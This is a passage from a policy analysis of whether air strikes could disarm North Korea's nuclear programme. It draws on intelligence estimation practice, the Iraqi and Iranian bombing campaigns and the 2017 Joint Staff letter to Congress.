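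An attacker choosing what to bomb would want the stricter setting, whereas one worried about what the list omits would want the looser one.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they rest on different information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, imagine two analysts who both start at a 5 per cent chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. They note that both analysts would presumably have gone higher if they had shared what they knew. If the imports and exercises are independent evidence, Bayes' theorem gives a combined figure of 84 per cent. If both analysts had reacted to the same report, there would be no reason to go above 40 per cent.

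CIA analysts have experimented with this kind of arithmetic. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, the intelligence analyst Jack Zlotnick argued that a piece of evidence seldom settles a question and usually only makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The agency published a handbook of Bayesian analysis in June 1975. Its analysts also tried the method on several political problems, and *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that the results for the Middle East, the most complex case, were "less satisfying" than the others. In arms control, *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) uses linked probabilities, based on a design from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, to help an inspector judge whether an object is really a nuclear weapon or whether the host country has cheated. The inspector already has the object, so this example does not help with finding hidden ones.

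All of these calculations use estimated probabilities. Their main benefit is that analysts must say how often they would expect to see the same evidence at an innocent site. The DIA's briefers apparently never gave the White House such a figure for Kumchang-ri.

### What confidence labels add and leave out

American intelligence agencies seldom publish probabilities for particular sites. They use set phrases for likelihood and separate labels for confidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives percentage ranges for seven phrases. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Low, moderate or high confidence refers to the quality of the sources and reasoning. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

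"High confidence" is therefore not a probability. Analysts can have high confidence that the chance of something is about even, as they would with a coin toss. The label is still useful, because a 70 per cent judgement that rests on one defector is more fragile than one that rests on years of images and intercepted messages.

A confidence level does not tell readers how likely a judgement is to be true. When a senior official said in 2007 that confidence in North Korea's enrichment programme had fallen from high to medium, listeners could not tell whether the agencies now thought it 90 per cent likely or 60. A paper released by the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence staff, says that the official standards never defined the confidence levels, that agencies disagreed about the criteria, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The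 paper reflects information up to April 2019, and some agencies may have tightened their rules since.

Even the likelihood phrases are too coarse for planning a disarming strike. Suppose analysts are "almost certain" that they have identified each of 20 sites correctly, which on the official scale means 95 to 99 per cent certain. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right about all 20 is between 36 and 82 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would require about 99.5 per cent certainty about each site, which is above the top of that range.

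Numerical estimates can still cause confusion. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that, if all the advisers had seen the same evidence and seemed equally credible, he should have averaged their figures, which gives 69 per cent for estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95. They conclude that a range is equivalent to its midpoint for someone choosing what to do.

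That is right for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether bin Laden was in the house, but not for a list of targets that share the same uncertainty. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1 for all 20 targets. Using the midpoint, 0.95, gives a 36 per cent chance of total success. The correct figure is 56 per cent, the average of 12 per cent (if p is 0.9) and 100 per cent (if p is 1). Planners therefore need to know how uncertain p is and whether the same doubt applies to every site.

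Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts that in January 1976 the DIA tried putting percentages beside its judgements and grading its confidence in the sources A, B or C. It then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letter grades, which the agency dropped that July. It kept the percentages until at least August 1977. Readers who liked the trial may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is weak evidence of what most readers wanted.

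Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, reports research that found Canadian analysts were reluctant to express probabilities as numbers because numbers were hard to calculate, might suggest false precision, and would let managers score analysts' performance. But she also notes that people differ considerably in what they take probability words to mean.

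Friedman and Zeckhauser would replace the usual confidence labels with a statement of how far an estimate could move if the agencies kept looking. They imagine two reports that both put bin Laden's presence at 70 per cent. In one, analysts have no way left to collect more, and a month later the figure will probably be between 60 and 80. In the other, there is an even chance that new intelligence will settle the question within the month. A leader has much more reason to wait in the second case. At Kumchang-ri, where negotiators had a realistic chance of getting Americans inside, a label of "high confidence" would have left out the most useful fact about the estimate, that a visit could overturn it. Waiting is also risky when the targets can move. Obama worried that bin Laden might notice the surveillance, and North Korean launchers could leave their bases while analysts were still checking.

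## What attackers had missed in Iraq and Iran

Planners can rarely check their estimates of what a target list leaves out. Iraq was an exception, because inspectors spent years there after the 1991 Gulf War and could compare the coalition's targets with what they found. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026, but inspectors have not returned to any of the sites damaged in 2025.

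### Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991

On 16 January 1991, the day before the air war began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites. Planners added others during the war, reportedly bringing the total to eight. UN inspectors later uncovered more than 20, and described 16 of them as "main facilities", according to FAS. The opening list therefore included less than 10 per cent of the sites, and a list of eight would have included less than 40 per cent.

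According to FAS, Iraq divided its programme into sealed-off projects and gave individual sites several names. Analysts could not easily tell which site a name in a document referred to, and inconsistent English spelling made this harder. Analysts of North Korea's missile bases have had the same trouble.

The coalition knew where other sites were but misclassified them. Al Furat, near Baghdad, was producing centrifuges. Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams said the coalition had not attacked the plant because it was thought to be "a general industrial facility" (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

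Seven months after the war, American officials still gave conflicting accounts of a second site, Al Atheer, a weapons research centre south of Baghdad. Williams said that aircraft had "neutralized" it. Senior Pentagon officials quoted in the same article blamed bad weather and poor intelligence for the failure to knock out both sites. Inspectors had Al Atheer's main buildings blown up in 1992, so the bombing had evidently left them at least partly standing.

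The coalition also missed the places where Iraq kept its nuclear material and equipment. Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*, a CIA study of whether bombing could have exposed troops to radiation, lists burial sites and warehouses that would have held such items. The coalition bombed none of them. Iraq moved some of the contents after the war to deceive inspectors.

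The record for chemical weapons was similar. Inspectors investigated far more suspected sites than the United States had identified or attacked, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign. Khamisiyah, which inspectors first visited in October 1991, had not been on the list of nuclear, biological and chemical targets.

Locating a site did not guarantee its destruction. The coalition knew where the Baghdad nuclear research centre was, and on the third day 56 F-16s attacked it in daylight with unguided bombs. The centre was one of the three most heavily defended areas, and the Air Force regarded the raid as a failure. According to GAO, the Air Force called the follow-up by F-117 stealth aircraft a major success. But GAO found that many official claims about the F-117 and guided bombs were overstated or impossible to verify, and that several major targets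 had suffered less damage than the Pentagon told Congress.

### How inspectors found the rest

The ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors in. Iraq's declarations were false, but inspectors could now travel, take samples and follow up tips. In June 1991 a team tried to enter a military base and saw lorries leaving by another gate with parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed the convoy. That September another team found weapon-design papers in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the car park for four days to try to recover the papers.

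The programme turned out to be enormous. Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press account from the time, reports that experts who reviewed the early findings thought it had employed at least 10,000 people. Much of the programme's physical plant was damaged or destroyed, but officials said Iraq was hiding key equipment that had survived. The scientists had come through almost unharmed.

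Iraq concealed a great deal for four more years, even with inspectors in the country. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of maraging steel (a very strong alloy used in centrifuges) and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to the export-control website exportcontrols.info. Iraq presumably feared that Kamel would reveal them anyway.

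By 1995 inspectors had worked in Iraq for four years with far greater powers than the IAEA normally has, but the documents and materials came to light only because a senior insider left. A target list compiled from satellites and intercepted messages would very likely have missed them.

The surviving materials did not amount to a bomb programme, and American searchers found no revived programme after the 2003 invasion. In the 1990s, though, an outside government could not have known whether Iraq's intact teams of scientists were waiting to restart work on a bomb, as some inspectors suspected.

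### The Scud hunt

Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles, all with conventional warheads, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Scud-related targets. Most hit fixed launch sites, factories and suspected hiding places, and only about 215 were aimed at mobile launchers.

Aircrews claimed to have destroyed around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. After the war, investigators could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of them. Crews had probably hit decoys, tanker lorries and other vehicles that looked like launchers from the air or on radar.

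The coalition controlled the sky and had aircraft circling over the launch areas. Patrolling crews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to bomb it in only eight cases. The flash of a launch showed them where the launcher had been, but the Iraqi crew drove off within minutes, usually before the aircraft could find it.

The patrols may still have reduced launches, which fell from nearly five a day in the first ten days to just over one a day afterwards, perhaps because crews had to hide for longer between shots. Such a reduction would be useful in a long conventional war but not in a disarming strike.

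Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, as Lieber and Press argue, and the coalition would do better with today's radar satellites and drones. But the episode remains good evidence that wartime claims of destroyed launchers can be wrong by a very large margin, a problem that better sensors do not settle. An attacker who believed such claims in Korea might conclude that the danger had passed.

### What outsiders knew about Iran

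Iran was a far more open target than Iraq because it had told the IAEA where most of its nuclear sites were. It had declared 22 facilities, plus one other location that used nuclear material. In 2018 IAEA inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in the country and had put about 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment, according to Báo Mới's *Vì sao IAEA không thể tiếp cận các cơ sở hạt nhân*.

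Inspectors had lost some of their access in Iran before the bombing began. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. The IAEA also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges at that time, so it no longer knew how many Iran had. Crisis Group noted that Grossi was already warning that he had less confidence in the agency's knowledge.

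An older dispute concerned sites that Iran had never declared. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) point out in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA had investigated Iran's covert nuclear work from 2002 to 2015 and opened a new major inquiry in 2019. The agency's assessment of 31 May 2025, two weeks before the attacks began, covered four undeclared locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found that the assessment contained clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme.

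| Site | Before the June 2025 strikes | What inspectors have been able to establish since |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, two enrichment plants | Declared and inspected | Attacked in 2025; entrance buildings damaged again by March 2026; no access |
| Fordow, enrichment plant inside a mountain | Declared and inspected | Attacked in 2025; no access |
| Isfahan, conversion and fuel plants | Declared and inspected | Attacked in 2025; no access |
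| Isfahan tunnels | Declared store of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent | Vehicles at an entrance in early 2026; contents unverified |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Pickaxe Mountain, south of Natanz | Tunnels that Iran had linked to its enrichment programme | Construction continuing; never inspected |

Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an immediate visit, which the agency cancelled when Israel attacked the next day. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to" attack. The agency still does not know precisely where the plant is, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear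 Sites* (2025) concludes that it was meant to be inside the Isfahan tunnels. If so, the attackers may have hit it while targeting the tunnels for another reason.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the dispute over damage

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, using its heaviest penetrating bombs on the first two. The IAEA later assessed that the attacks had affected seven declared facilities that held nuclear material and an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen of the 22 facilities were not damaged.

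The damage assessments differed widely. Within days, a leaked preliminary DIA assessment put the setback at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that key facilities would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon settled on a setback of one to two years. In September the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

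Nobody from outside Iran had entered the halls by then, so the institute's figure must rest on the number of machines installed before the attack and an inference that few survived. The inference is reasonable, since centrifuges spin very fast and a sudden loss of power or a nearby blast can wreck them. But a count of destroyed machines does not show how long Iran would need to make a bomb, which depends on what it still has elsewhere and above all on its enriched uranium.

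### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, but they have not seen any of the stockpile since.

The stock matters because most of the enrichment work is already done. Making 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium from it would take about 44 kg of the material and 56 SWU, if the operators left 20 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. Eleven centrifuges with the P-2's capacity of 5 SWU a year could do that in a year, compared with about 950 starting from natural uranium. Enriching the whole stock, enough for ten such batches, would take about 110 machines a year, which is half a per cent of the number the strikes are said to have destroyed. A real plant would need more, because very small cascades are inefficient, but it could still fit into a modest room.

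The material is also easy to move. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the 440.9 kg would take up about 130 litres. Operators have to divide it among many small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few lorries could carry them all.

As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had "already adopted special measures" to protect its equipment and materials and promised to explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. It has not done so. Iran may have moved uranium, sealed tunnels or only switched off machines.

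In July 2026 Grossi said the agency believed Iran's enriched uranium was still at the country's nuclear facilities, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The agency based this judgement on satellite images and earlier inspections. In early 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels but could not tell what the vehicles carried.

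Inspectors use seals, cameras and regular measurements to keep an unbroken record of where nuclear material is, which they call "continuity of knowledge". Once the record breaks, putting the cameras back does not restore it. Inspectors have to find and measure everything again, and anything missing might have been buried, destroyed, moved or recorded incorrectly from the start. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026 the gap in the record had lasted 17 months.

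Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, blames the attackers and told the board that before the attacks the agency had known where every gram of Iran's material was. He is nearly right about the declared stock, since inspectors had verified 98 per cent of the 60 per cent uranium. But his claim does not cover material from the undeclared locations, or Iran's centrifuges, which the IAEA had been unable to count since 2021.

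### The second war and the position in late 2026

Inspectors regained part of their access for some months after June 2025. In September the IAEA and Iran agreed on inspection procedures, but Iran ended the agreement in November, after the agency's board voted to criticise Iran. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran never let them into a damaged site.

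On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. The IAEA stopped its inspections. Its satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Another strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

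Inspectors returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. Iran allows those visits because Russia insists on them, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish think tank in Washington. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), rightly stressed that this is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. The agency also said it was "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan enrichment plant, according to *IAEA unable to verify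 Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

Five days later Grossi told reporters in Vienna that Iran had a lot of unverified nuclear material: "We cannot say where it is, and we cannot say what happened to it" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*, 2026, in Arabic). The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran, Russia and China say the fighting has to end first. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added that the IAEA must also condemn the attacks.

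### Tunnels that nobody has inspected

Pickaxe Mountain is the most closely watched of Iran's remaining sites. The Institute for Science and International Security considers it a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme, from making parts to enriching uranium. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported in July that work there continued while there was little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reported that Grossi said in September that satellite images showed activity around the complex, but the agency did not know what was happening inside.

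Other reports claim that Iran has already moved centrifuges into the mountain. CSIS could neither confirm nor deny this from satellite images, according to Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show* (2026).

On 25 November the institute drew attention to another site, at Behjatabad, 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear site. Crews began clearing ground there in December 2025, started on a second tunnel area in June 2026 and recently began building an outer barrier that would enclose about 50 square kilometres. The institute said the site's function was unclear and suggested it could be for missiles or other major weapons, but added that "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out" (quoted in The Times of Israel, *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility*, 2026).

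Like Kumchang-ri at the same stage, Behjatabad has fast digging, strong security and a suggestive location. The institute also says that Iran has built many dispersed sites of this type, so without other evidence, any one of them is unlikely to be nuclear. Behjatabad's position midway between two nuclear sites is weak evidence, since a missile base could be there too. The institute has handled the uncertainty better than the DIA did in 1998, by publishing the rival explanation along with the suspicion.

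### What carries over to North Korea

In Iraq in 1991, the coalition had to find an undeclared programme for itself, and it had found fewer than one site in ten when the war began. In Iran, the attackers mainly struck places that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited, so their success is almost no evidence of how well they could find a secret plant. North Korea falls between the two. Foreign governments know of its three publicly identified enrichment plants, but no inspector has ever checked a full declaration of its programme. The Iraqi figure cannot be applied directly to North Korea, because satellites are far better than in 1991 and American agencies have studied North Korea for much longer than they had studied Iraq.

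Both cases suggest that attackers with command of the air can wreck large buildings once they have identified them. Iraq's air defences collapsed early, and coalition aircraft could attack the same target repeatedly over six weeks. GAO warned that the unusual conditions of that war limit how far its lessons apply elsewhere. An attacker in Korea would have to suppress working air defences while trying to destroy nuclear weapons before North Korea could fire them, and might get only one attempt.

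Iraq and Iran both kept firing after they were attacked. Iraq launched missiles until the last days of the war. In November 2026, almost nine months after the second attack on Iran, Bahrain was still intercepting Iranian aerial attacks and American aircraft were bombing a missile launch site on Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Attackers could withstand this because the warheads were conventional and neither country could reply with nuclear weapons. If North Korean launchers survived at a similar rate, some would probably carry nuclear warheads.

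Iraq and Iran differed most in how much attackers could learn after the strikes. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. Iran accepted no such terms, so what the strikes missed is still uncertain. North Korea would be more likely to act like Iran, because a government that still had nuclear weapons would have little reason to let inspectors in.

After a strike on North Korea, inspectors would also find it harder to work out what was missing. In Iran, the IAEA has a measured figure of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium to compare with whatever it eventually finds. Published estimates of North Korea's stock run from 330 to 1,860 kg. If inspectors found 500 kg there, they could not tell whether that was nearly everything or less than a third.

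### Whether strikes drive programmes into hiding

Opponents of preventive strikes argue that a government that is bombed learns to disperse, bury and conceal its work. Their standard example is Iraq, where Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, a French-built plant under IAEA inspection, in 1981. Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret. By 1991 it had more than 20 sites, and because foreign planners had missed nearly all of them, the next attack was far less effective.

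Iraq may have wanted weapons before 1981 and might have started a covert programme alongside the reactor even without the bombing, so the sequence does not prove that the bombing caused the secrecy. The loss of Osirak closed off Iraq's quickest source of plutonium, and Iraq had no bomb when the war came ten years later. The change from an inspected reactor to a hidden enrichment programme could have lengthened or shortened its path to a weapon.

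Governments also hide nuclear work without being bombed. North Korea concealed its enrichment programme for years, though nobody has ever struck its nuclear sites. Iran built its plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, long before the June 2025 strikes. It had also declared Pickaxe Mountain's link to enrichment before then, so the strikes cannot explain why the site exists, though they may explain why work there has continued. Eslami said Iran put facilities underground to protect them from attack, not to conceal them, according to JNS's *Iran*. The two motives are hard to separate because a deep tunnel serves both.

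In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). This hardly helps supporters of the strikes show that they worked, because an observer would see the same thing if Iran had abandoned the bombed sites and moved the work elsewhere. Behjatabad would be better evidence for the critics, since crews started it six months after the first attack, but only if it turned out to be nuclear.

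Iran let inspectors into its enrichment plants until the day the bombing started and has not let them back since. Relations were already bad, and Iran chose to keep inspectors out of damaged sites that the IAEA thinks they could visit safely. But the attacks gave it a reason that other governments will understand. Iran now argues that inspections during the war would gather intelligence for further attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. It has published no proof that the IAEA passed on secrets, but an attacker would not have needed leaked secrets, because the main sites were on a public list. North Korean negotiators asked to declare their own sites could point out that Israel and the United States bombed the sites Iran had declared.

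## The 2017 Joint Staff letter and how complete a target list must be

American officers seldom discuss in public how much of North Korea's nuclear programme they could destroy. The best-known exception is a letter that the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent to two members of Congress in October 2017. The Joint Staff wrote that only a ground invasion could make an attacker completely certain of destroying the whole programme, and few military aims require that certainty. Commentators often cite the letter as proof of a broader claim, that only an invasion could destroy the North's weapons.

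### The request and the reply

On 26 September 2017, three weeks after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, both Democrats and veterans, wrote to Defence Secretary Jim Mattis. President Trump's threats against North Korea had alarmed them. They asked how many people a war would kill, how the United States would prevent "devastating North Korean retaliation", and what plans it had for the humanitarian disaster that would follow, according to *Reps. Lieu and Gallego Send Letter Asking Mattis to Provide Casualty Estimates* (2017), published by Lieu's office. They gave Mattis 30 days to answer.

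Rear Admiral Michael Dumont, vice director of the Joint Staff, replied on Mattis's behalf on 27 October, Asia Times reported. Lieu and Gallego released the reply on 4 November, as Trump was starting a tour of Asia. Dumont wrote that nothing short of a ground invasion could find and eliminate every part of the North's nuclear weapons programmes "with complete certainty". Dumont himself put the whole phrase about finding and eliminating the programmes in quotation marks, as the sentence printed in The Japan Times shows.

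Those marks suggest that Dumont was repeating the lawmakers' words. The two passages of their letter that Lieu's office quoted in its announcement do not contain "complete certainty", so they don't confirm this. But Dumont also put quotation marks around "contain escalation", as the NZ Herald reported, and around a phrase about best-case and worst-case casualties, which suggests that he was answering a list of questions. Lieu had already argued in early October that only a "massive ground invasion" could ensure that all the weapons were located and destroyed, according to Newsweek's *War with North Korea Would Be 'Unbelievably Bloody'* (2017). The standard of complete certainty therefore probably came from the lawmakers, and Dumont was telling them what it would take to meet it.

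Dumont did not estimate how much an air attack could destroy. He offered a classified briefing, with the intelligence agencies, on how American forces would counter a nuclear response and eliminate weapons in "deeply buried, underground facilities". He declined to give a rough casualty figure because it would depend on the length and intensity of a North Korean attack, how much warning civilians received, and how quickly allied forces hit back.

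On the day of the release, Lieu, Gallego and 14 other veterans in Congress left out the qualification "with complete certainty" when they announced that the Joint Chiefs had confirmed that a ground invasion was "the only way to destroy North Korea's nuclear arsenal" (Ted Lieu's office, *Rep Lieu Leads 16 Veteran Member Statement on Dangers of Ground Invasion*, 2017). Destroying an arsenal is a lower standard than destroying every component of a programme with complete certainty. Associated Press' *'Bleak' assessment of toll of destroying North Korea nukes* (2017) kept the qualification but dropped the quotation marks, so readers would have taken the standard to be the Pentagon's own.

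The lawmakers also made a stronger claim about chemical weapons than Dumont had. He called it "an open question" whether North Korea would use them. Gallego and Lieu (2017) wrote for CNN at the end of November that the Joint Chiefs saw strong reason to suspect that it would use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### What officers thought air power could do

Mattis and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned Congress in June 2017 that a war would devastate Seoul and that American forces could not initially prevent this, according to *Defense Officials Warn of Seoul's Destruction in War With North Korea* (2017). Dunford stressed the threat from conventional long-range artillery, which would remain even if an air attack destroyed every nuclear weapon.

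Lieutenant General Jan-Marc Jouas, who had retired from the US Air Force, wrote about the nuclear sites. As deputy commander of US forces in Korea from January 2012 to December 2014, he had helped to plan for a North Korean attack. He sent his letter on 7 November 2017 to Lieu, Gallego and Senator Tammy Duckworth, another veteran, and Lieu released it three days later (Ted Lieu's office, *Rep Lieu Releases Letter from Former Deputy Commander of US Forces Korea*, 2017). He listed four things that would hamper the search for targets:

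- North Korea's underground facilities are hardened and hidden.
- Its mobile missiles can move quickly.
- Satellites do not watch the country all the time, and mountains block the view of aircraft flying at a distance.
- Air defences would drastically reduce the use of drones.

Jouas concluded that a limited attack was "very unlikely" to eliminate North Korea's nuclear capabilities completely. He thought it was far more likely to end the 1953 armistice and restart the war. His point about drones bears on Lieber and Press's argument that launchers can now be found, because their highest figure for road coverage depends on stealthy drones flying inside North Korea. His point about satellites has weakened since 2017 because allied governments have launched more.

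In January 2018 General Paul Selva, Dunford's deputy, was more optimistic. Press reports quoted him as telling journalists that American forces could destroy most of North Korea's nuclear missile infrastructure if they had to. His claim is consistent with Dumont's and Jouas's, because a limited air attack could destroy most of the missiles but miss some, and the attacker would then need troops to check what was left. But "most" could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. If North Korea has 60 warheads, destroying 55 per cent would leave it with 27, and destroying 95 per cent would leave it with three.

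### Whether an invasion would find everything

Dumont's sentence implies that an invasion would be enough, as well as necessary. The search of Iraq after 2003 gives some reason to doubt that it would be enough.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after the invasion. It could enter any building, read captured documents and question the officials who had run the programmes. In October 2003 its first head, David Kay, told Congress that his teams had not yet examined about 120 of Iraq's roughly 130 known ammunition depots, some of which were enormous.

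The group's final report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. This answered the main question, which no satellite could have done. The search was much less successful with small objects. The group recovered a few dozen old chemical munitions, and by 2006 the US Army put the total at about 500. In 2014 the New York Times reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 between 2004 and 2011. They dated from before the 1991 war, and Iraqi officials had probably lost track of many of them.

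One of the most important nuclear finds came in June 2003, when Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge work, voluntarily handed over centrifuge parts and drawings that he had buried in his garden in 1991. UN inspectors had spent most of the 1990s in Iraq without finding them.

The invasion also made some known material harder to trace. The IAEA had sealed powerful explosives at the Al Qaqaa complex, south of Baghdad. In October 2004 Iraqi officials told the agency that about 340 tonnes had disappeared and blamed looters, though American officials suggested that Iraq might have moved some of it before their troops arrived. In 2005 the survey group said it could not rule out a transfer of weapons to Syria before the war, although it thought an official transfer unlikely.

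North Korean warheads would be easier to trace than old shells in some ways, because there are far fewer of them and the units that guard them presumably keep careful records, which an occupying army could capture. But Iraq's army turned out to have no weapons to move or fire, whereas units loyal to the North Korean government would be moving warheads while the invaders advanced.

An invasion would also give North Korea more time than an air attack would. In 2003 American forces took three weeks to reach Baghdad, across mostly flat country and after months of preparation in Kuwait. Yongbyon lies beyond Pyongyang in hilly country, and the missile base at Sinpung-dong is 27 kilometres from China. Jouas warned that the United States could not build up its forces before a Korean war began and that reinforcements would take days to months to arrive. If the United States tried to build up first,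 North Korea would see the troops coming. Either way, North Korea could use or move its weapons before soldiers reached them.

Special operations troops might reach a few sites sooner. The NZ Herald reported that they would probably lead the hunt for the weapons, and that their command had taken over coordinating such missions in 2016. But they would need to know where to land, so the same intelligence gaps would limit both raids and bombing.

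Chinese troops might also occupy the northern border area during the war, and American teams could then search the bases there only with China's consent. Dumont told the lawmakers that American plans allowed for intervention by other countries, and that China or Russia might prefer to avoid a conflict or even cooperate. With that cooperation, an occupying army would probably account for nearly all the warheads in the end, which is a reasonable reading of Dumont's sentence. But by then North Korea would already have had weeks to use the warheads.

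### From gaps to restraint

Many opponents of a strike move quickly from the gaps in intelligence to the conclusion that the United States should not attack. The full argument has four steps:

1. The target list is incomplete.
2. North Korea could use the weapons that an attack missed.
3. It would use them.
4. The harm would be greater than what the attack achieved.

Anyone who rejects one of these steps can accept all the evidence about hidden sites and still favour a strike.

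### Whether the list is incomplete

American commanders know more than the public record shows. South Korea's military knew of the Sakkanmol missile base well before CSIS published its report on it, and the classified target list may be complete.

The officials best placed to know have not claimed to have a complete target list. Dumont had access to the classified material when he wrote, and Jouas had worked on the war plans until three years earlier. In 2010 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, had not known about the enrichment hall at Yongbyon. These are modest reasons for doubt, since officials would not advertise a complete list if they had one.

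But the argument holds even if the list is complete, because nobody can show that it is. A planner with all 60 warheads on the list would see much the same evidence, and have much the same confidence in it, as a planner with 57. Only the attack would reveal the difference. Even with a classified list, it would be difficult to prove a failure rate low enough for a disarming strike.

### Whether North Korea could use what was left

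North Korea may not be able to fire a warhead that survives the bombing. The warhead might be behind a collapsed tunnel entrance, its launcher might be wrecked, or its unit might have lost contact with headquarters. Interceptors would also stop some of the missiles that were launched. Advocates of a strike can therefore argue that the attacker has to stop each weapon at only one of these points, which is easier than finding every warhead.

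This is a good point, but it lowers the standard only somewhat. Suppose an attack destroys 54 of 60 warheads, each of the other six has a one-in-three chance of reaching a working launcher, and interceptors stop half of those fired. Each surviving warhead then has a one-in-six chance of landing, and the chance that at least one lands is about two in three.

To strand the warheads by cutting these links, the attacker still has to find launchers, exits or command posts, and North Korea hides those too. If one bunker controls everything, destroying it may break all the links at once. Some may hold, though, if the army has rehearsed for the loss of its headquarters. North Korea's 2022 law, discussed below, threatens a launch in that situation.

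### Whether it would use them

Kim would have strong reasons to hold back. If he fired a nuclear weapon after a limited strike, the United States would almost certainly destroy his government. If he held back, his remaining warheads would still protect him from an invasion. Other governments have responded with restraint to attacks on their nuclear sites. Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and Iran responded to the American strikes of June 2025 by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning.

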